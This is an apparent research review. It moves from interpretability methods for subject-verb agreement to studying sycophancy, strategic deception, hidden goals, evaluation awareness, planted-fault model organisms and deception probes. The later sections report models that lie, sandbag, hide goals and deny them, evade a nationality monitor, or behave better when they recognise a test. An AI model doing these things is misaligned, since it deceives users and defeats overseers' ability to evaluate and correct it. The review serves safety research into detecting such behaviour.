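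The circuit also explains agreement less well in the simplest sentences, where nothing comes between subject and verb. Inserting the circuit's values from "the guard" into longer sentences gave a sufficiency of only 53 to 59%, compared with 85 to 93% in the opposite direction. The model's preference for the right verb is strongest in these short sentences (6.49), yet the circuit accounts for a smaller share of it than in any other construction. Other components probably contribute more when the subject's number doesn't have to be carried across intervening words, which would fit the separate mechanism for adjacent words that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for GPT-2.

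### Methods that overfit

A method that learns from examples can also fit them too closely. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared activation patching, which involves no training, with DAS, which trains a direction. They mainly studied filler-gap dependencies, and did not study agreement. In the filler-gap sentence "the man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so no object can follow the verb. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "her".

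Activation patching picked out the same components of Pythia-1b on sentences with the training vocabulary and on sentences built from a second template with entirely different words. The directions DAS learned did not carry over to the new sentences. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS underestimated the role of the early and middle attention layers, so a researcher relying on it would have placed the mechanism too late in the network.

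The comparison between patching and DAS is not quite even, because patching swaps a component's whole output and so needs no fixed direction that could fail on new words. Its consistent results show that the same components matter, but not that they encode the information in the same way. DAS may have failed because it learned accidental features of the training words, as Kumon and Yanaka think, or because the direction itself differs between the two sets of sentences.

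DAS matched patching more closely when applied to single attention heads. Yao and colleagues used it this way to find the one-dimensional number signal in Pythia-1b's main head, though they tested that direction only on new sentences from the original template.

Activation patching doesn't always find shared mechanisms. Kumon and Yanaka also studied words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. Three attention heads stood out across the filler-gap constructions, but the important components for "any" and "ever" varied from one construction to another. This makes the evidence for shared components in agreement somewhat more credible, because the same kind of test can fail to find them.

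### A direction that the model does not use

A direction can pass tests on new sentences and still not be the one that the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

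output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ varies with x but does not affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always 0.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines h₁ and h₂. If we take a run with x = 1 and replace its position along this direction with the position from a run with x = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, a route that is normally inactive, but the output is what a researcher would expect from the direction that carries x.

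Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first. They searched the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and, separately, the residual stream just after that layer. The layer turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output.

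The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without the part that later weights ignore | Whole vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer does nothing useful. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the layer holds two real signals that normally cancel out, which could also explain these results, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

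### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a real representation normally has some part that later weights do not use, so removing that part can make a good direction look bad.

Wu and colleagues use the example of h₃, which is plainly the right direction in the small network. They calculate that removing the ignored part makes the swap give 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, but in this network it restores the output to exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has a single output and both remaining vectors point the same way. The small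 network therefore can't be used to determine whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The swap in the feed-forward layer changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argued that several components often share a signal, so swapping one matters if it removes almost half of the preference, even if it rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

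The two groups' measurements agree well. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and the one in the feed-forward layer changed it in about 4%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that later layers receive at a word position passes through it.

Neither group used agreement, but their argument helps in judging which agreement results to trust. In Pythia-1b's main head, swapping the number direction had about the same effect as swapping the whole head, with no sign of the mismatch seen in GPT-2's feed-forward layer. The head's 256 values also feed into a vector of 2,048, so its output weights need not ignore any of them. The DAS directions in Arora and colleagues' comparison are more doubtful, because swapping them changed the verb more than replacing the entire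 vector did.

### When several explanations fit

The dispute raises the broader question of whether there is only one correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues note that when the small network's hidden layer is described in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction takes over the role of h₃. Both descriptions give the same output for every input. They argue that the usual description is preferable because, in a real transformer, such a rotation would mix heads with feed-forward layers, which seem to do different kinds of work. This argument appeals to simplicity, and swapping values cannot prove it.

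*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations are unique in this sense. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites it as evidence that they are not, and identifies a further problem with alignment maps, which translate a network's internal vectors into the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as "the subject is plural". DAS allows only linear maps. With sufficiently complex nonlinear maps, the second paper found a near-perfect match between algorithm and network even for networks that could not do the task. Such a map can in effect compute the variable itself from whatever traces of the input remain, then supply an internal vector that happens to produce the right output.

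Linear maps matched almost perfectly only in the fully trained network, and the match improved as the network's performance did. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore keeps it informative, but its conclusions depend on assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly.

Neither paper is about agreement, and the evidence that models encode number linearly doesn't come from DAS alone. Hao and Linzen switched BERT's verbs between singular and plural using directions from ordinary probes, which weren't trained on the model's choice of verb.

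Yao and colleagues' checks suggest how much an agreement circuit depends on the method used to find it. They ranked Pythia-1b's neurons in two ways, one that counts effects passing through later feed-forward layers and one that doesn't. The two lists shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the circuit were in the top 35 of both lists and of a third based on integrated gradients. The most important neurons are therefore fairly secure, but the membership of any much larger circuit depends on the method. All three rankings are based on slopes, however, so they could be wrong in the same way.

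### Components that the circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues also replaced the neurons outside the circuit, in the same layers and positions, with values from randomly chosen sentences. Even when the subjects of those sentences differed in number from the original, the preference for the right verb barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.54. So the circuit contains nearly all the useful number information in those layers and positions. But averaging out everything there, including the main head, still leaves 17% of the preference.

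Some of the rest comes from known routes, such as a second head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition, and some could come from backup components that take over after ablation. Makelov and colleagues mention that GPT-2 has such backups for the heads that copy the name in the indirect object task.

A researcher could look for backups in Pythia-1b by replacing the main head's output with its average and measuring which later components then add more to the logit difference. Yao and colleagues do not report this test, but their scores for single heads suggest that backup heads play no large part. The five highest scores (67, 14, 6, 4 and 3%) add up to about 94%, and the total should be much lower if other components made up for most of each loss. This argument is rough because the effects of heads in different layers can overlap.

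Components that oppose the right answer also complicate the scores. Averaging out any one of the circuit's five anti-agreement neurons strengthened the preference for the right verb by 3 to 7%. A score for the whole circuit is therefore a net figure, because losing support for the right verb and losing opposition to it partly cancel out. Makelov and colleagues mention similar opposing heads in other tasks. Nobody has established what the anti-agreement neurons are for.

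### The model's own mistakes

A full explanation of agreement should also account for the model's errors. Yao and colleagues did not test whether their circuit produces the errors that Pythia-1b still makes on sentences with an attractor.

None of the transformer circuits described so far explains such mistakes, because researchers found those circuits by changing only the subject's number. The earlier LSTM circuit, by contrast, predicted which verb in a nested clause the network would get wrong.

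One lead comes from Kumon and Yanaka, who multiplied the outputs of their three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5. Pythia-1b also became more accurate on agreement, but only in sentences with a distracting noun. They suggest that these heads help the model follow sentence structure in general. If both papers number heads from zero, one of the three, head 6 of layer 7, is also the third most important head for agreement in Yao and colleagues' ranking. This head is not part of the 18-neuron circuit.

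A direct test would keep the subject fixed and change only the attractor. When the model gets the verb wrong after "the guard near the doctors", one could replace the circuit's values with those from "the guard near the doctor". If the model then chose the right verb, the attractor's number would be reaching the verb through the circuit. If nothing changed, the error would come from outside the circuit.

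### Checks for a claim about agreement

A sound claim about how a model handles agreement should now pass at least the following checks. The Pythia-1b circuit passes some of them.

| Check | Result for the Pythia-1b circuit |
|---|---|
| It works with new words | Passed, with 13 new subjects (82%) and 36 new verb pairs (85%) |
| It works in new sentence structures | Passed for relative clauses, failed with an adverb before the verb |
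| A trained direction has no more effect than its whole component | Roughly passed |
| The same method fails on an untrained model or on arbitrary answer words | Not reported |
| Different ranking methods find the same components | Passed for the 18 neurons |
| Other components do not take over after ablation | Not reported |
| It explains the effect of changing only the attractor | Not reported |
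| It accounts for the model's errors | Not reported |

The missing checks would take little computation. On a single graphics processor, Yao and colleagues needed one or two seconds to measure necessity or sufficiency on a whole test set, and about two minutes to train DAS on one layer.

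## How deception and hidden goals differ from agreement as objects of study

Research on agreement depends on knowing which verb is right and on being able to change the subject's number without changing much else. Safety researchers who study sycophancy, strategic deception or hidden goals often have neither advantage. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the view the user expresses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it.

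| What makes agreement convenient | Sycophancy | Deception | Hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone disputes the right answer | True of facts, not of taste or morals | The label depends on what the model believes | The label depends on what the model is trying to achieve |
| The answer is one word | Possible with yes-or-no questions | Lies usually run to whole sentences | A goal shows only across many actions |
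| A small edit makes a minimal pair | Nearly, by changing the user's opinion | The edit also changes facts, context or motive | A fair comparison needs two models |
| Examples are plentiful | Easy to produce | Few cases that researchers agree on | Few cases, all hard to confirm |
| Tests can rule out known shortcuts | Agreeing with a user who is right looks the same | A trained reflex can produce the same lie | Different goals can produce the same actions |
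| Recognising a test is unlikely to matter | It may matter | It may decide the result | It may decide the result |

### Changing only the user's opinion

Sycophancy comes closest to agreement. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add an opinion to a question and then reverse it. One version might be "Do video games make kids smarter? I'm certain they do", and the other "I'm certain they don't". The model has to answer with a single token. Their score is

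S = log₁₀ { [P(yes after a nudge to yes) + τ] / [P(yes after a nudge to no) + τ] },

where each P is a share of the test questions and τ is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of questions after one nudge and 30% after the other, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30.

On moral disputes from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Very high scores should be interpreted with care because they can depend heavily on τ. In one condition of another task, choosing the better of two answers, Mistral scored 5.97, which is possible only if it chose answer A about 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other. With τ = 0.001, the same behaviour would score 2.97.

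Changing "key" to "keys" changes which verb is correct, whereas reversing the user's opinion should not change a good model's answer. The user has added no new facts, so Bhalla and Gligorić attribute any shift to social pressure. But people are often right about things they are sure of, so a confident opinion can itself be evidence, and some shift may be reasonable.

A one-sided test can also mistake a correct answer for sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) had a simulated user take each side of a topic in turn. On whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and with the other 95%. On the shape of the earth, it agreed with one side 0% of the time and with the other 100%, so it was holding to its own view.

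When a user challenges an answer the model has already given, researchers also need to know whether the model would have changed it without the challenge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same conversation with only the challenge deleted. This is a good control for behaviour, but deleting the challenge shifts the later words, so the two runs don't line up position by position as they do in agreement experiments.

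Free-form answers are even harder to study. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly even when the options swap places, then checks whether a wrong opinion changes the answer. Open questions had no fixed sycophantic answer, so the researchers had to generate one and filter the results with another model. They report no sycophancy rate for those questions.

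### Changing only whether a statement is a lie

Smith and colleagues discuss a test prompt in which the model plays a guard at an underground facility that holds secret documents. After a security breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were. A researcher might want a second version that differs only in that the guard isn't lying.

| Edit to the prompt | Likely reply | What changes besides honesty |
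|---|---|---|
| Remove the breach | "The documents are secure", now true | The facts |
| Remove the guard's reason to hide the breach | An admission | The motive and the reply |
| Say that the scene is from a play | "The documents are secure", with nobody to mislead | The context |

After any of these edits, patching would find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. With the first edit, those components might register only that a breach occurred. Combining many different edits could average out some of these side effects, but the researcher would still have to know which replies were lies.

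Even the original reply is a doubtful example of deception. Gemini wrote it like fiction, with descriptions of the guard's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this test set, it often named an AI safety researcher. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character.

Other prompts seem to change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to that identity and was hard to talk out of it. Smith and colleagues think "I am Qwen" may then be an honest answer. If so, a researcher who labelled it a lie because Gemini gives another name elsewhere would train a detector on a wrong label.

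A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice does allow a minimal pair, because changing "Alice" to "Bob" changes one word and makes the answer correct. But the model may have learned only a reflexive response to the name, without trying to influence what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. Testing whether the dog is deceiving its owner on purpose requires varying what the owner seems to believe and seeing whether the dog adjusts.

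Hidden goals add another unknown. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its only actions in a plain conversation are the words it produces.

### Long answers, disputed labels and recognised tests

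When a behaviour spans many words, deciding whether it occurred requires judgement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that sycophancy benchmarks measure different things, such as how many rounds of pushback a model withstands or how much it protects a user's self-image. It also cites a concern that the benchmarks' automated judges have not been checked against human perception.

Even a full transcript may not show whether a model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. The summaries would look the same whether this was a plan to evade the monitor or a habit acquired in training.

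If deception is rare, examples are also harder to collect. The agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues uses 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit. If a model deceived someone in one conversation out of 10,000, collecting 300 examples would take about three million conversations and a reliable way to identify the deceptive ones. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

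A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at noticing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's internal vectors, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction was only partial and may have had other effects, so 8% may not be the rate in real use, but the original 0% was clearly misleading.

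Many language models seem able to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six models, and in each model a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where chance is 0.5.

The evidence on whether models act on this information is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. It also cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. Both results can be right, since the models and tasks differed. Edits to written reasoning also do not rule out that a model recognizes a test without saying so.

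*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it realises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A circuit found during a test may therefore explain only how the model behaves in tests.

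### Planting a fault on purpose

The main remedy is to train a model to have a known fault and then check whether a method finds it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that when faults arise naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

The 2023 proposal *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, but train it to give helpful and harmless replies in conversations marked as training. They then mark a conversation as deployment and see whether the model follows the original instruction. The proposal also ranks demonstrations by realism, from the weakest evidence, a fault that appears only because researchers trained or prompted for it, to the strongest, a fault that appears despite training designed to prevent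 it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) restore several of agreement's advantages in *How to train your model organism*. They trained models to take biased shortcuts on multiple-choice medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. For each bias, they built two sets of questions that differ only in whether the triggering feature is present, and measured how often the model chose the biased answer in each. Rates of 90% with the feature and 5% without it, for instance, would mean that the bias depends on the patient's sex, while 90% in both sets would mean that the model had learned to diagnose arthritis regardless of sex.

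Some labels remain uncertain even when researchers plant the fault themselves. Smith and colleagues note that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) shapes what a model does, but may leave researchers unsure what it believes. A model trained to lie may have learned only a reflex, and a model trained on documents containing a false fact may not believe it. Checking is harder if the model has also learned to hide what it believes.

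### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, argue that training on a narrow set of examples can make the planted topic unnaturally prominent in the model. In one case, a model with an implanted false fact had traces of it in its internal vectors even before anyone asked a relevant question. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces by comparing fine-tuned models with the originals. A method could do well on these models by detecting traces of the training.

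The training may also damage the model. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had taught a hidden decision rule. Their general chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. Retraining on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of this. Another remedy is to average the weights of the two models:

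new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

A smaller q keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the fault.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports similar damage in AuditBench, a well-known collection of models with planted faults. In one group of these models, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned a fictional AI or laboratory from the training documents. One of AuditBench's developers commented that they had trained the models without reasoning, which probably explained why the models' reasoning was broken. The developer added that their main results came from other models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak but agreed that the planted behaviours were too prominent for a difficult test.

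Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by planting the same harmless habits in models with several training methods. Although each habit was about equally frequent in all versions, the training method strongly affected how easily researchers could detect it from a model's internals. Habits mixed into the model's normal training were often among the hardest to find.

Realism can also make detection easier. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models, one method, the logit lens, worked better on those whose general abilities were closer to the original model's. The logit lens uses a model's output matrix to translate its internal vectors into words. A natural training process and undamaged abilities are different kinds of realism, and they can have opposite effects on test results.

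The essay *On Model Organisms* compares models with planted faults to mice bred to develop cancer, whose tumours may differ from human ones. Its author would reserve "model organism" for models from normal training, such as Google's Gemma series. Cloud and Slocum give some reasons for less pessimism: companies' own later training is also fairly narrow, and a future model's tendency to scheme might be prominent or fragile in the same way as a planted one.

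### What clean examples can establish

The argument for clean examples is that a method that fails when researchers know the answer deserves little trust when they don't. Szablewski and colleagues reason this way. They doubt current methods partly because those methods struggled even with the original model available for comparison. The DeepMind team reports learning more from concrete tasks than from measuring how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct vectors. The team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

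A sound method can still fail, for example because the model is damaged or because the vectors were poorly chosen, as when principal component analysis missed grammatical number. Researchers should therefore check that the test case was sound and the method was properly applied before rejecting it for a particular use.

Success is harder to interpret in studies of deception and hidden goals than in studies of agreement. Christopher Potts, who helped compare methods for finding the number direction, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that researchers should analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems chosen to illustrate a method. Sharkey and colleagues object to "streetlight interpretability" on similar grounds. A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* thought that if researchers supply any of the bad behaviour themselves, the experiment provides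 no evidence of what a model would do unprompted.

*Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes models built to be as hard as possible for a safety method from models meant to resemble the real case. If a planted fault is harder to handle than a natural one, a method that works on the planted fault should also work on the natural one. A commenter objected that this is only a hope, and that such models can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent.

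The DeepMind team would choose a test by asking whether success would make researchers more confident about the real goal. By that standard, agreement is a good test of whether a method can find a known variable, but a poor test of whether it can detect lies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports this approach but objects that the approach gives researchers no way to notice when a test is no longer a good guide to the goal.

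Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can yet check this, because checking requires examples that researchers are confident are strategic deception.

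## Whether directions for deception and character work as the number direction does

The directions for grammatical number set a high standard for other directions inside a model. A simple probe can read a subject's number along a few directions, and Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's choice of verb by flipping them, without making BERT worse at predicting other words. Safety researchers have looked for similar directions for truth, deception and harmful character traits, hoping to detect or suppress unwanted behaviour. To detect a behaviour, they only need to be able to read its direction, including in situations unlike those in the training data. To suppress it, they also need changes to the direction to change that behaviour without affecting others.

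### Truth in simple statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran the closest counterpart to the agreement experiments in *The Geometry of Truth*. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using template statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", where changing one name makes the statement true or false.

True statements also tend to be more probable than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth might detect probability instead. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, using text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability diverge, so the models must encode something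 about truth beyond probability.

This encoding is more general in the larger model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction. In both models, probes trained on the two kinds of comparison correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

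To test whether the models use such a direction, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They added this difference to the model's vectors at the end of a false statement and asked the model to label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scored the response as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect is the share of the gap in this score between false and true statements that the added vector closes, like sufficiency in the Pythia-1b experiments.

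For the opposite test, they subtracted the same vector at the end of true statements. The table shows the effects on statements about Spanish words when the directions came from other data.

| Data and method used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
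| Cities with negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities with negations, ordinary probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best directions change the model's answer almost as much as changing the statement itself would. The ordinary probe classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference in means did, but its direction had much less effect in the smaller model. How accurately a direction classifies statements as true or false is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly it controls the answer.

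The last row is harder to explain, because a direction for likely text should not affect judgements of truth this much. But truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this test can't fully separate them. Marks and Tegmark add that they can't use their simple statements to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. They also measured only the "TRUE" or "FALSE" answer, which doesn't show what else the change affected.

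Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models trained to predict text encode truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps to predict what comes next. They showed that a one-layer transformer can develop a truth encoding in this way.

### Deception probes in new settings

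A model can represent a statement as false without intending to deceive anyone, so a deception probe needs a different contrast. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known method, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025. The researcher prompts the model to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other, inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply in both, and trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. The probe's input excludes the last five tokens, so it might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

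The two inputs are nearly a minimal pair, but they differ in the role the model is told to play, so a probe can succeed by detecting role-play rather than deception. Even so, the original probe scored an AUROC above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive reply above a randomly chosen honest one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

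Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The score was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it has learned, and the average was 0.689. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of layer for only 2.7%. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So deceptive replies are easy to separate from honest ones within a dataset, but the original contrast often gives the wrong direction.

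A better direction for detecting deception may exist. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's replies in role-play scenarios. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then used labelled examples from each new setting to choose 8 to 15 of the role-play data's principal components, and retrained the probe on the role-play data using only those components. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. When a language model chose the components from descriptions, without examples from the new settings, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing these components changes the model's output.

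A probe may also fail because it learned the wrong property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to tell an ally whether a secret value was 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the true value only from conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. In the ally's conversations, the true value always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe could have learned to read either one. A probe for the subject's number would have the same problem if none of its training sentences contained an attractor.

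Training a probe on both kinds of conversation raised the score to 1.000, so a very low score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just have read a copy of the secret value, which was in the prompt. Jayabahu studied what probes can read and didn't test whether the model uses that information.

### When a lie and the truth have the same words

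A model that says "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it knows the answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used such denials to test whether a direction detects lying or only certain words. Their data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models.

They had models play deceptive and honest roles, then subtracted the average vector for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones. In three of the four models, the resulting direction ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. But nearly all the lies about knowledge were denials (125 of 139 for Llama 3.3 70B), so checking whether a reply denies knowledge scored 0.916 on them. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with exactly the same sentence (78 lies and 112 honest denials), the role-play directions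 did no better on Llama than random directions might, because they had mostly been tracking the wording.

A different contrast worked better. Al Zami and colleagues paired questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer, and inserted the same denials after both. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. None of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies with cutoffs that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

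More varied training data may solve part of the problem. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model should know is false. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one had it. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with a score of 0.995. Scores were at least 0.904 for five of the eight models, about 0.82 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective on seven of these models.

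One of the models provides something close to a minimal pair. It promotes a fictional cloud company when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves normally when the prompt describes the user as being on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The denials to free users are also lies only if the model still has the goal when it isn't acting on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting.

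These results don't establish a single direction for lying, because the probe was a small transformer that read several layers and many word positions at once. Simply asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the logits of "No" and "Yes" worked equally well, with a median score of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. The team also kept only lies that another model could recognise from the written reasoning, which may have removed harder cases.

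Their linear probes scored at least 0.98 on a different test for every model except the smallest. This test used politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China often answer falsely. But true and false answers to these questions also differ in wording, so the test is less strict than one with identical denials.

### Steering a model's character

Persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a description of the trait and takes the difference between the model's average vectors when it does and does not show the trait. The replies in the two groups can also differ in topic, tone and length. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*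 that Chen and colleagues reported two limits. The vectors predicted behaviour mostly by distinguishing types of prompt, and negative traits tended to change together.

Adding or subtracting these vectors changes a model's behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested two ways of using them on three models. Subtracting a vector while the model writes brought the trait below 6%. The replies generally remained coherent, but suppressing hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B reduced coherence to 40%.

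The second method, preventative steering, adds the vector while the model trains on examples of the unwanted trait and removes it afterwards. This is meant to keep training from building the trait into the weights. When the trait was hallucination, the method changed the attack success rate, which is how often the model complies with harmful requests, much more than it changed hallucination. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest steering.

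| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 points as Tang and colleagues increased the steering, so that test would not have revealed the side effect. Here the side effect was welcome, and steering may have partly repaired damage from the fine-tuning, which had made the models much easier to attack. But steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small changes like this could be due to chance.

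Related traits can shift too. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to sound more nervous also made it more careless, by 18% as much.

The clearest example of poor specificity concerns sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* computed a direction from cases where Llama 3 8B agreed or disagreed with a user. Steering towards disagreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with true statements, such as "the earth is round", by 14%. The model's vectors for the two kinds of agreement lay in different subspaces, so they could be told apart. But the steering direction overlapped equally with both, so it could not target one alone.

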